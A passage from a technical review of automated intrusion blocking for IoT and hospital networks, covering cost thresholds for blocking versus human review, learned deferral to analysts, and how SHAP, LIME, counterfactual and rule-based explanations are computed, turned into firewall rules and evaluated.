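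Nobody has tested this design as a whole. Tolay presents it as a conceptual framework and research agenda, and the paper contains no new measurements. The fast filter has the best evidence, because Tolay built and tested a version without AI in 2025. That version counted packets from each source and acted when the count passed a fixed limit, such as 800 a second. On a Raspberry Pi 4, it dropped more than 97% of a flood of about 30,000 packets a second, and the Pi kept working. Without the filter, the Pi became unreachable within seconds. Detecting the flood, blocking the source and messaging an administrator took less than two seconds in total.

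The test shows that a cheap gateway can block quickly and tell a person afterwards. It provides less evidence about how often such a gateway would block the wrong device, because the flood came from a single laptop on the same network and was far above the limit. An ordinary camera that sends 8 megabits of video a second in packets of 1,200 bytes produces about 830 packets a second, which would exceed the example limit.

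Other researchers have built related components. According to Tolay's review, Bachl and colleagues ran a decision tree inside eBPF in 2021, and Farasat and colleagues combined XDP filtering with a neural network in 2024. Tolay has since measured the overhead and stability of explanations, but only offline, on recorded traffic. The expiry times, reversals and special rules for critical devices are still only planned. Tolay proposes ten test configurations for them, including one that disables reversal in the laboratory to measure how much longer wrong blocks would last.

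### A heart procedure interrupted by a virus scan

The policy's caution about medical devices has some basis in experience. On 8 February 2016, doctors in a US hospital were performing a cardiac catheterisation, passing a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart, while a system called Merge Hemo displayed and recorded the patient's vital signs. *Anti-Malware Scan Stops Cardiac Catheterization Procedure* (Alder, 2016) recounts the record of the case kept by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. The computer lost contact with the monitor, the screen went black, and the staff could no longer see the patient's readings. They restarted the application, which took about five minutes while the patient lay sedated, and then completed the procedure successfully.

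Antivirus software on the computer caused the crash. IBTimes UK's *Heart surgery patient left at risk after computers crash during operation* reports that the software was scanning for viruses every hour. The manufacturer's instructions were to exclude patient data and medical images from the scans, but the hospital's software scanned everything. The record attributes the crash to the hospital's configuration and lists no fault in the device. Healthcare Dive likewise reports that the investigation attributed the event to customer error.

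The software did what someone had configured it to do, at a moment when that was dangerous. It had not mistaken anything for an attack. The human error was made beforehand, in the configuration. A reviewer in a security team could have done little during those five minutes, because the people who knew a patient was on the table were in the operating room, and they needed to restart the application whatever the cause.

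This case shows that a security tool can put a patient at risk by causing an interruption of only a few minutes, and a rule for automatic blocking has to take that risk into account. The tool was an ordinary antivirus program on a computer attached to medical equipment, so the case is not evidence about AI. A single report also can't show how often such interruptions happen, and hospitals may well miss some because a screen that goes black during a scan looks like any other crash.

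### When to block first and ask later

Suppose the system receives an alert about a device. It must either block the device at once and have a person review the block, or leave the device connected until the person decides. Let p be the probability that the alert is a real attack, L the loss from a real attack during the wait for review, and B the loss from a wrong block until someone reverses it.

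Waiting costs L if the attack is real, so its expected cost is p·L. Blocking first costs B if the alert is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·B. Blocking first is cheaper when

p·L > (1 − p)·B, or p/(1 − p) > B/L

which is the same as p > B/(B + L).

For the corridor camera, let the harm of losing the picture until someone restores it be one unit, so B = 1. If an attacker controlling the camera would cause 20 units of damage before the review, L = 20 and the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. For an infusion pump, a wrong block might interrupt treatment, so let B = 500 and keep L at 20. The threshold is then 500/520, or about 96%. An alert with a 50% chance of being real is therefore enough to block the camera immediately, but not to block the pump before someone has checked.

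Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a formula of the same form to decide whether an analyst should investigate an alert or close it. They weight a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives a probability threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. Because a model's raw score is often a poor estimate of the true probability, they correct the scores before applying the threshold. They evaluated their method with simulated decisions on a public dataset, without human participants.

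The correction matters even more when attacks are rare. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless records gives an event a score of 0.9, and that this score is accurate for data with that balance. The odds of an attack are then 9 to 1. On a network where one record in 10,000 is malicious, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. An engineer who entered 0.9 as p would block the camera, although the correct figure is far below the camera's 5% threshold.

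A low threshold can also produce many wrong blocks. The detector in the earlier worked example raised 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day, so 9% of its alerts were real. That is above the camera's threshold, so the rule would block on every camera alert. If all the alerts concerned cameras, the wrong blocks would cause a loss of 1,000 units a day, and the blocks on real attacks would prevent a loss of 1,980. This assumes that each wrong block lasts no longer than planned. If a backlog doubled the time people took to reverse them, the wrong blocks would cause a loss of 2,000 units, and waiting would lead to a smaller loss than blocking.

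L and B also grow differently over time. In a 40-second flood, L stops growing within a minute, while B grows for as long as a wrongly blocked camera stays blocked. If B = 1 stands for one hour without a picture and nobody reviews the block for a day, B rises to 24 and the camera's threshold rises from 5% to 55%. In a slow intrusion, L keeps growing as well, which favours blocking early.

The most important assumption is that the reviewer is right. The rule stops counting at the review, as if the person always released the healthy devices and isolated the hijacked ones. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. Three analysts at one organisation triaged the same unranked alerts, and their agreement was no better than chance. One passed on 62% of the alerts for investigation, another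 24% and the third 17%.

Reviewer errors change the threshold if reviewers tend to leave a device as they find it, blocked or not. A reviewer who confirms blocks without checking turns a short outage into an indefinite one, which makes B much larger than the estimate. A reviewer who doesn't act on waiting alerts makes L larger instead. If reviewers misjudge cases equally often whether or not the system has already blocked the device, their errors add the same expected harm to both options, and the threshold stays the same.

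The rule also assumes that a correct block does no harm, which is doubtful for medical equipment. Isolating a pump interrupts its communications whether or not an attacker controls it. If the block does harm B in either case, blocking first is better only when p·L is greater than B, so p has to exceed B/L. The camera's threshold hardly changes, since B/L is 1/20, or 5%. For the pump, B/L is 25, and a probability can't exceed 1, so the system should never isolate a pump without asking. The 96% threshold therefore depends on the assumption that a correct block is harmless.

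Graded responses reduce the problem because they have a smaller B. Suppose a rate limit on the pump causes 5 units of loss if the alert is false and prevents 12 of the 20 units of loss if it is real. The limit is then justified when the probability of an attack is above 5/17, or about 29%. Using the earlier figures for full isolation, isolation has a lower expected loss than the limit only when that probability is above 98%. These numbers are invented, but a hospital can use even rough estimates of the loss from each response to identify which devices should never be on the automatic list.

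An attacker could also exploit the rule by forging traffic in a device's name to make the device look malicious, so that the defence cuts it off. Tolay recommends checking network addresses against the device inventory and the part of the network the traffic came from, because an address alone is easy to fake.

### Passing on the cases a person would judge better

The blocking rule assumes that somebody will eventually review every alert. With learned deferral, a model uses past cases to estimate where its decision is likely to be worse than a person's, and sends only those alerts to a person.

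Passing an alert to a person helps when the person is more likely to be right than the model, which is not always the case when the model's confidence is low. Suppose a model classifies 80% of the alerts that follow firmware updates correctly, and an analyst with the maintenance calendar classifies 99% correctly. Passing these alerts to the analyst prevents many errors. If both are right only 60% of the time about encrypted traffic in an unfamiliar protocol, passing those alerts on takes the analyst's time without reducing errors, even though the model's confidence is lower there.

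Early versions of the method assumed that a person was always available to review a case, at a fixed penalty per case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides the cases into batches, such as one day's work, and limits how many each expert can take per batch. The limit has to apply to short periods because spare time on Thursday does not let an analyst review more alerts on Monday.

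*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies the queue for human review on social media, where Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. Platforms typically send a post to a person when the model's score falls between two fixed limits. Lykouris and Weng show that on a busy day too many posts fall between the limits and reviews come late, while on a quiet day reviewers sit idle as the model misjudges posts just outside the limits. They propose sending a post to a reviewer only if the expected loss from leaving it to the model outweighs the delay it adds for other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting.

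Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best policy for a language model backed by a limited pool of experts. Let c be the cost of a wrong answer, h the model's accuracy at its current level of confidence, and M the full cost of sending one more case to the experts, including the longer wait for cases that come later. The system should defer when

c·(1 − h) > M

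Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 20 and the model is right 90% of the time at this level of confidence, so the expected loss from letting it decide is 2. If the queue is empty and M, the loss from deferring a case, is 1, the case should go to a person. If a backlog has raised M to 3, the model should decide, although neither the case nor the model has changed. The accuracy below which cases go to a person has fallen from 95% to 85%. When the queue is full, the system cannot defer any cases.

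A deferring system also has trouble learning how accurate it is, because it gets the right answer only for cases a person reviews. If the model happens to do well in its first few reviews at some level of confidence, the system may stop deferring such cases and never correct its overestimate of the model's accuracy. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system assume the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows, so it sends more cases to people at first and fewer as reviews accumulate. Lykouris and Weng instead reserve a place in the queue for a case chosen mainly for what the system will learn from it.

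Both methods assume that the human verdict is correct, and neither has been tested with a security team. Saketos and colleagues tested theirs on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Their method also treats successive cases as independent, like patients arriving at a clinic, whereas an attacker can choose when alerts arrive. An attacker who sets off hundreds of plausible alerts fills the queue and makes each further review harder to justify, so the model judges the important alert without human review. Tolay lists exhausting the administrator's attention among the attacks a gateway should expect, and proposes merging duplicate alerts, ranking them and limiting how fast they reach a person. Tolay acknowledges that these measures may delay an important alert.

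## How an explanation of an alert is computed and turned into a blocking rule

A reviewer cannot tell from a score of 0.90 what to check, so many detectors come with a second calculation that explains the score. It uses the detector and the traffic record that triggered the alert. Its output may be a list of features with their shares of the score, a change to the record that would have prevented the alert, a rule, or a paragraph of text.

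None of these outputs alone shows that the traffic was an attack. If a firmware update and a hijacking give the hospital camera the same feature values, they get the same score and explanation, so the reviewer still has to find out who owns the new address.

### Dividing the score between features

SHAP divides the rise in a score among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 game-theory method for sharing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the rise in the score as the winnings.

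Suppose the camera's alert score depends on a high packet rate and a new destination. The score is 0.10 with neither, 0.50 with the high packet rate alone, 0.20 with the new destination alone and 0.90 with both. The two features reinforce each other, so the amount each one adds to the score depends on which is added first.

| Order | Packet rate adds | New destination adds |
|---|---|---|
| Packet rate first | 0.40 | 0.40 |
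| New destination first | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

SHAP reports the averages. They sum to 0.80, which is the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90. A negative share would mean that a feature lowered the score. For any number of features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the score when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in the score when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the weight given to that change, equal to the proportion of all orderings of the M features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both weights are 1/2.

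Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division has three properties at once: the shares and the starting score add up to the final score, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature has a larger effect. An older method for decision trees lacks the last property because it follows only the order in which the tree checks the features. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small models of disease risk and shows that the older method gives coughing less credit in the model where coughing has the larger effect.

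### Baselines and missing features

An analyst can see from the shares how much each feature raised the score above a baseline, here 0.10. Whoever sets up the tool chooses the baseline, often the average score over a set of background records. If those records are the camera's normal traffic, the shares show why this night scored higher than a normal one.

Suppose the engineer instead uses a record of an earlier firmware update, which already includes a new destination. The baseline is then 0.20, and the entire rise of 0.70 is attributed to the packet rate and none to the new destination. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar example and conclude that both answers are valid because each compares the same record with a different reference. But an analyst who sees a zero beside "new destination" and does not know the baseline could easily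 conclude that the address played no part in the alert.

SHAP also needs scores for records with missing features, and most detectors cannot accept blanks. The tool can fill the gap with one fixed value, with values from background records, or with values that are plausible given the features that are present. Sarpong and Commey note that background values and plausible values give the same shares only if the features are independent.

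Traffic features are rarely independent. For example, a camera's packet rate and data rate rise together. If the explanation tool keeps the high data rate but takes the packet rate from an idle device, the detector has to score a record of a camera sending high-quality video in two packets a second. No real camera could do that, so the score may be meaningless.

*HiFi-XAI* (Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for plausible values. Its method finds the training records most similar to the alert, fits a small statistical model to them and draws the missing values from that model. However, the algorithm it describes draws complete records from the neighbourhood and overwrites the known features, without checking that the rest of each record fits them. The method should make impossible combinations rarer, but they can still occur.

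Plausible values also have a drawback, because they can give credit to a feature that the detector never uses. Suppose a detector uses the packet rate but not the data rate, the two always rise together, and the score rises from 0.10 to 0.90 when they do. With background values, the packet rate gets the full 0.80. With plausible values, knowing either rate is enough to predict a score of 0.90, so each gets 0.40.

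An engineer debugging the detector needs the first answer. The second may suit an analyst who wants to know which observations accompany a high score. Neither identifies a cause in the network. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations, which can be interpreted as causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

### Why tree models are faster to explain

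Two features give four combinations to score. The 39 features in Tolay's IoT data give about 550 billion, and Kitsune's 115 statistics give about 4 × 10³⁴. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features, so for most detectors the tool has to score a sample of combinations and estimate the shares.

Decision trees allow an exact shortcut. A tree has a limited number of leaves, the end points that hold its scores, and every combination of known and missing features leads to some of them. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP works as follows:

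1. It starts at the top of the tree with all the combinations at once.
2. When the tree checks a feature, the combinations that include it follow the branch that matches the alert's record. The others follow both branches, weighted by the share of training records that went each way.
3. The algorithm records what proportion of the combinations of each size arrives at each leaf. It needs the sizes because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on them.
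4. It calculates each feature's share from those proportions and the scores at the leaves, then adds up the shares from all the trees.

For M features and T trees with at most L leaves and a maximum depth of D, the work falls from order T·L·2ᴹ to order T·L·D². With 100 features and trees of depth 10, 2ᴹ is about 10³⁰, while D² is 100. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining an XGBoost model of 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds, but Tolay found that the time differed more than 400-fold between two kinds of tree model.

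The shares are exact only for a particular way of filling in missing features. TreeSHAP can fill them in using either the branch weights or background records, and the two methods give different shares when features are correlated. TreeSHAP does not work for neural networks such as Kitsune's autoencoders.

### Fitting a simple model around one alert

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which shows how a detector behaves for records close to the one that raised the alert. It needs no access to the detector's inner workings:

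1. Make many altered copies of the record, for instance by replacing some of its values with normal ones.
2. Run the detector on each copy and note the score.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with a few features, to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

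L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the detector, x is the original record, z is an altered copy, and z′ lists the features the copy kept. L is the weighted error of the simple model, and Ω penalizes its complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use Ω to cap the number of features in the model. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weights shrink as that distance grows.

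In the two-feature alert, suppose the four versions of the record occur equally often and each removed feature halves a version's weight. The original then has a weight of 1, each version with one feature removed has a weight of 1/2, and the version with both removed has a weight of 1/4. The best linear fit with these weights gives the packet rate 0.60 and the new destination 0.30, while SHAP gives them 0.55 and 0.25.

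LIME's coefficients sum to 0.90, although the score rose by only 0.80, because the fitted model does not have to match the detector at any point. For the alert, the fitted model predicts 0.87, while the detector's score is 0.90. The coefficients also depend on the neighbourhood's width, σ. They move towards 0.70 and 0.40 when the neighbourhood is very narrow, and towards 0.55 and 0.25 when it is very wide. Lundberg and Lee found a weighting that makes the fitted model match the detector at both the baseline and the alert, so the fit always recovers SHAP's shares. Their Kernel SHAP method uses this weighting to estimate the shares for any type of detector.

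LIME can reveal when a model makes correct predictions for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to examine a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A traffic detector could similarly learn an accidental pattern in its training data, such as an address range that only the laboratory's attack machines used.

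A linear model fits badly if the detector's score changes abruptly or irregularly near the alert. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user, which would at least warn an analyst not to trust an explanation that fits poorly.

### The smallest change that cancels an alert

A counterfactual explanation shows the analyst what would have had to differ for the alert not to occur. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions about people, who could use them to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. For an alert, the tool searches for x′, the closest record to x with a score below the alert threshold.

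If the camera's threshold is 0.60, restoring the normal packet rate lowers the score to 0.20, and removing the new destination lowers it to 0.50. Either change alone cancels the alert, even though the packet rate's SHAP share is more than twice the destination's. At a threshold of 0.40, removing the destination would no longer cancel the alert. The SHAP shares would be the same at both thresholds, because SHAP divides the score among the features without using the threshold.

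An analyst can act on this more directly than on a share of 0.25. If the alert would have disappeared with a familiar destination, the next step is to find out whose address it is. An attacker could use the same information to evade the detector by making the change that cancels the alert. The search also needs limits, or it may return a record that no device could produce.

*Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) generates such records with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. It compares this method with existing ones on three datasets and condenses many individual counterfactuals into general rules for filtering attack traffic.

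### Detectors that people can read directly

Some detectors are simple enough for an analyst to follow their decisions without a separate explanation. *Enhancing AI transparency in IoT intrusion detection using explainable AI techniques* (Wang, Azad and colleagues, 2025) uses two such models, decision trees and logistic regression. Each path through a tree is a series of conditions, such as "packet rate above 500 a second" and "more than ten new destinations". Logistic regression gives each feature a fixed weight. The decision tree reached 99.68% accuracy on CICIDS2017, a dataset of office-type traffic, so a readable model can be accurate. Wang and colleagues still add SHAP and LIME, partly to show which features matter across the whole dataset.

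*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to write the rules, then runs the detector without the network. The network is trained only on harmless traffic. For each harmless connection, it produces a range for each relevant feature, such as a mean packet length of 430 to 610 bytes and 9 to 22 packets sent. A compiler then merges overlapping ranges into fewer rules that cover the same traffic.

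A connection raises an alert if it fits none of the rules for the server it contacts. The explanation lists which conditions of the nearest rule the connection violates. This is much like a counterfactual, because the distance to that rule shows how far the connection was from being treated as normal.

The explanation always matches the detector because both consist of the same rules. Fu and colleagues also tested methods that extract rules from an existing detector, and even the most faithful method gave a different verdict from the detector on up to 7.17% of connections. A faithful explanation can still describe a wrong verdict. For example, IDSForge flagged 0.5% of harmless connections on one IoT dataset.

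The compiler produced 15,850 rules for CICIDS2017. An analyst can easily read the one nearest to an alert, but nobody is likely to read them all to check what the detector lets through.

### Rationales written by a language model

A language model can turn technical output into a paragraph that suggests what kind of attack would fit the evidence. Given only the alert, the model writes its own interpretation, which may bear little relation to how the detector computed the score. Adding SHAP scores to the input lets the model describe the features that influenced the detector, though it may still add claims of its own.

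Awasthi and colleagues take the second approach. Their system calculates each feature's share, selects the ten most important features and puts them in a prompt. A language model then describes the likely attack, its purpose and the technical evidence.

To create training examples for the model, they ran detectors on the CICIDS2017 and CICIoT2023 datasets. For each attack that a detector correctly identified, they combined the most important features with the attack's name, its purpose and a description of the technique. This automated process produced more than 50,000 examples, and they trained the model on 10,000 chosen at random.

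These examples include only correctly detected attacks and no false alarms, so the language model would probably write a convincing attack story about the camera's firmware update too. Awasthi and colleagues warn that a language model can turn poor attributions into a fluent but misleading account. Better attributions do not solve this problem, because the attributions for a false alert can be perfectly accurate.

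In Wang and colleagues' example of a helpful explanation, the system reports packets of twice the normal size from a particular address, "consistent with a DDoS attack signature". An analyst can check the size and the address against the traffic, but the mention of an attack is an interpretation, and a large backup might fit the same measurements. Kumar and Thing (2026), in *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, also aim to express a detector's reasons in terms that match what analysts already know.

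### From an explanation to a firewall rule

Explanations can also be used without a person reading them. *xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses explanations of neural-network detectors to write blocking rules automatically. If a detector reports only an anomaly score, a firewall can do little except block the whole device. If the explanation points to connection requests from one address, the firewall can drop those requests and let other traffic through.

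xNIDS works in six steps:

1. **Find the relevant history.** Detectors such as Kitsune judge a packet partly by earlier ones. xNIDS looks for a short stretch of past traffic that reproduces the original score to within 0.01. It then tries leaving out one device or protocol at a time and drops whatever makes no difference.
2. **Create altered copies.** As in LIME, the tool changes the inputs and runs the detector again. It samples recent inputs more heavily because they usually influence the score more.
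3. **Fit a simple model.** Some traffic features depend on each other. A TCP port number means nothing unless the packet uses TCP, and a packet that uses TCP cannot also use UDP, the main alternative. xNIDS therefore groups related features. Its objective penalises both the number of groups and the number of individual features in the explanation, so only a few remain.
4. **Choose the scope.** The tool counts packets by address, port and protocol to decide whether the rule should cover one flow of traffic, one device or several devices.
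5. **Apply the operator's settings.** A whitelist protects critical services. A "passive" strategy blocks only malicious flows, an "aggressive" one blocks whole devices, and an "assertive" one keeps the scope from step 4.
6. **Write the rule.** The rule specifies a target, an action, a priority and an expiry time. xNIDS translates it into the format of one of four network control tools.

The rule for a flood of connection requests drops only TCP connection requests from one source to one target. If a device scans the network, the rule blocks all its traffic. If the hospital camera were flooding an outside server, a narrow rule could stop the flood while video still reached the recorder.

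Wei and colleagues tested the rules on recorded traffic with five types of attack. On average, the passive strategy blocked 74.28% of malicious traffic and 0.32% of harmless traffic, while the assertive strategy blocked 95.72% of malicious traffic and 1.46% of harmless traffic. The aggressive strategy blocked only slightly more malicious traffic, 97.34%, but much more harmless traffic, because infected devices also send legitimate data. These rates apply only while the rules are active.

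Narrow rules helped most with harmless traffic from infected devices. The detector had wrongly flagged 137,583 samples of it, and the original rules blocked 136,425 of them. Rules limited to the attack's connection requests blocked none, without any change to the detector. The explanations also helped the researchers find a problem with types of harmless traffic that were missing from the training data. The number of blocked samples of this traffic fell from 35,562 to 1,141, but only after the researchers retrained the detector with additional data.

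Narrow rules therefore limit the damage from a response, but they do not correct a wrong verdict. If the detector wrongly flags the camera's firmware update, an accurate explanation identifies the update server, and the resulting rule blocks traffic the camera needs. A person reading the explanation might recognise the manufacturer's address, but xNIDS would need that address on its whitelist to avoid blocking it.

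The expiry time matters for the same reason. In Wei and colleagues' example of a scanning device, the rule lasts as long as the system allows, so if the device were the hospital's own vulnerability scanner, it could stay blocked until somebody noticed. The temporary, reversible blocks that Tolay proposes would suit automatically written rules better.

### Later systems that write rules

Language models can write rules directly from captured traffic. In *GRIDAI* (2025), several language-model agents generate and repair rules for Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection program. One agent is told to examine an attack's contents, list the anomalies and the vulnerabilities it exploits, and write rules that pass Suricata's format check. The check catches rules that Suricata cannot run, but a correctly formatted rule can still match harmless traffic. The instructions also describe the input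 as attack traffic, so they give this agent no reason to check whether the alert was false.

IDSForge also produces Suricata rules, but they describe normal traffic. A connection to the protected server raises an alert unless it matches a rule. The rules resemble a manufacturer's MUD file but come from observed traffic. Like other detectors trained on normal traffic, IDSForge may learn to permit traffic from malware that was already active during training.

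Fu and colleagues replayed traffic through Suricata and measured a throughput of 7.8 gigabits a second. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed above 97.5%. Half of the test connections were malicious, which inflates precision.

Analysts still affect these rules after deployment by marking false alerts. When the rate of false alerts gets too high, the system retrains on the marked traffic and expands its rules to permit it. By design, the update keeps everything the earlier rules permitted, so if an analyst dismisses a real attack as a false alarm, similar attacks may pass without an alert until someone edits or removes the rule. Fu and colleagues leave protection against manipulated feedback to future work.

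## Whether explanations are accurate, stable and quick enough

An explanation tool can work as designed and still produce explanations of little use. For the hospital camera, it might attribute a large share of the decision to a feature that the detector barely used, list different features a second later for nearly identical traffic, or take so long that the gateway falls behind. Researchers test for these failures, but most of their tests only compare the explanation with the detector, and few check whether the explanation points towards an actual attack.

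### Four tests and what they miss

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the detector really used. It is easiest to measure for LIME, which fits a simple model around one alert. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, measure how well that simple model reproduces the detector's scores:

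R² = 1 − Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f(xᵢ) is the detector's score for altered copy i of the record, g(xᵢ) is the simple model's prediction, and f̄ is the average of the detector's scores. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, while 0 means the simple model does no better than always predicting the average. For the camera's two-feature alert, LIME gave the packet rate a weight of 0.60 and the new destination a weight of 0.30. That fit has an R² of about 0.93 if its four versions of the record count equally.

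Real detectors can be much harder to imitate. On a dataset of simulated office traffic, LIME's default linear model reached an R² of 0.047 for one XGBoost detector. Its coefficients were almost useless for understanding the detector, but an analyst would still have seen an ordinary-looking list of features. Replacing the linear model with a decision tree raised R² to almost 1. That score can overstate how well the tree imitates the detector, because researchers usually compute R² on the same altered copies used to fit the model, and a deep tree can memorise those. The experiment also covered only three records, each explained 30 times per configuration.

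When SHAP runs directly on decision trees, it has no fitted model to compare in this way, so researchers test it by removing features. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) replaces random groups of features with baseline values and checks whether the groups with the largest attributions cause the largest changes in the score. As with SHAP itself, the result depends on the baseline, and some altered records may be unrealistic.

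Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or the method is run again. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity of two lists of top features A and B:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two top-five lists share four features, they contain six different features between them, so J is 4/6, or 0.67. LIME can give different lists for the same alert because it creates its altered copies at random. Over repeated runs, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene found an average similarity of 0.99 for the top ten features in one configuration and 0.71 in another. Stability does not guarantee quality, however, since a tool that gave the packet rate as the reason for every alert would be perfectly stable.

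Sparsity measures how much an explanation concentrates on a few features. *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (Munilla and Khammas, 2026) rescales the attributions from 0 to 1 and calculates the share of features at or below each of eleven thresholds. The sparsity score is the area under the resulting curve. An analyst can check three features faster than thirty, but a high score doesn't show that the explanation picked the right features. Adding useless inputs to a detector also raises the score, because their attributions are close to zero.

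In some papers, completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in the score, which SHAP guarantees by design. Munilla and Khammas define it as the ability to explain any traffic record correctly, but they measure something narrower. They use the DeepFool algorithm to search for a very small change that would reverse the detector's decision. An explanation passes if at least one of its top features is among those DeepFool changed. This test is lenient because almost any explanation would pass if DeepFool changed many features slightly.

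None of the four tests depends on whether the camera was under attack. An explanation of a false alarm could pass them all.

### What an explanation costs to compute

Tolay timed TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for decision trees, on records from the CICIoT2023 dataset. The study compared a single decision tree, XGBoost and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many separately trained trees.

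| Detector | Time to explain 5,000 records | Average per record | Time to explain one record alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 701 seconds | 140 ms | 126 ms |
| Decision tree | 5.6 seconds | 1.1 ms | 1.3 ms |
| XGBoost | 1.5 seconds | 0.3 ms | 3.3 ms |

The three detectors were almost equally accurate, with F1 scores between 0.981 and 0.984 on the balanced test. The forest classified the 5,000 records in 0.025 seconds, but explaining them took about 28,000 times as long. Deep trees account for at least part of that time. The forest's trees had up to 20 levels, while XGBoost's had no more than eight.

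The ratio of explanation time to prediction time can be misleading. The decision tree's explanations took about 13,000 times as long as its predictions, mainly because the predictions took almost no time. Tolay ran the 5,000-record timings only once, on a PC with a ten-core processor. A Raspberry Pi would be slower, but these timings don't show by how much.

Even a delay of 140 milliseconds per explanation matters little if a person will spend five minutes on the alert. The random forest raised false alarms on 0.23% of harmless traffic, half of XGBoost's rate. On a network with a million records a day, that would mean about 2,300 fewer false alerts than with XGBoost and, at five minutes each, some 195 fewer hours of review. Explaining all the forest's remaining alerts would take the PC five to six minutes.

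Computing time becomes a serious problem when the system explains every record, including those it classifies as harmless. Explaining each day's traffic would then take 39 hours of computing with the forest, so the system would never catch up. XGBoost would need about five minutes.

Explaining only the alerts avoids most of this work but leaves every missed attack unexplained. Tolay therefore tested a policy of explaining all alerts, plus any record that the detector judged harmless but gave an attack probability above a low cut-off (0.65% for XGBoost). On the balanced test, this policy saved 15–23% of the computation while still explaining about 95% of missed attacks. Lowering that share to 90% raised the savings to 28–32%. On the main test set, which consists mostly of attacks, the savings were only 1.7–2.6% at the 95% level and 3.3–3.7% at the 90% level.

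A real network has the opposite mix, with almost all records harmless. Tolay's results on both tests imply that, under the 95% policy, about 53% of harmless records get an explanation when the detector is XGBoost. With a million records a day, the policy would avoid nearly half the explanations but still produce more than half a million. The PC could compute them in under three minutes, but no team could read them all. They would be useful only if analysts sampled them or another program searched them for missed attacks.

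Explaining only records with an attack probability between 40% and 60% saved over 99.5% of the computation but covered almost no attacks. The detectors had confidently classified many of the attacks they missed as harmless, so these fell outside that range.

### How much explanations change

To measure stability, Tolay took 100 records, half of them attacks, and made tiny changes to nine measurements, such as the data rate and the time between packets. Tolay counted only changes that left the verdict the same and moved the attack probability by no more than 0.05. The average similarity of the top-five lists was 0.89 for the random forest, 0.87 for the decision tree and 0.78 for XGBoost.

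XGBoost therefore took the least computing time to explain in bulk, but its explanations were also the least stable. Its median similarity was 0.67, so in a typical comparison, one of the top five features was replaced by another. That may not matter if the replaced feature contributed little, but it would if the analyst had been about to investigate that feature, for instance by looking up the camera's new destination.

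Explanations of attacks also shifted more than explanations of harmless traffic. For XGBoost, the average change in attribution size was 0.24 for attacks and 0.13 for harmless traffic, on a scale where 0 means no change. For the decision tree, the figures were 0.28 and 0.05. An average over all traffic therefore overstates how stable the explanations of attacks are.

Munilla and Khammas tested explanations more harshly, using DeepFool to alter records until they crossed the detector's decision boundary. For 100 records from each of three datasets, they compared the top ten features before and after the change. The table gives the average share of the original ten that remained in the top ten.

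| Dataset | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT (sensors and industrial devices) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| BoT-IoT (simulated smart-home devices) | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| N-BaIoT (nine commercial devices infected with botnet malware) | 0.32 | 0.43 |

N-BaIoT is the closest match for the hospital camera because its devices include cameras and its 115 features are much like Kitsune's. On it, SHAP kept about three of its ten features and LIME about four. Two random lists of ten would share fewer than one feature on average, so the explanations did not become meaningless, but an analyst would still have seen a largely new list.

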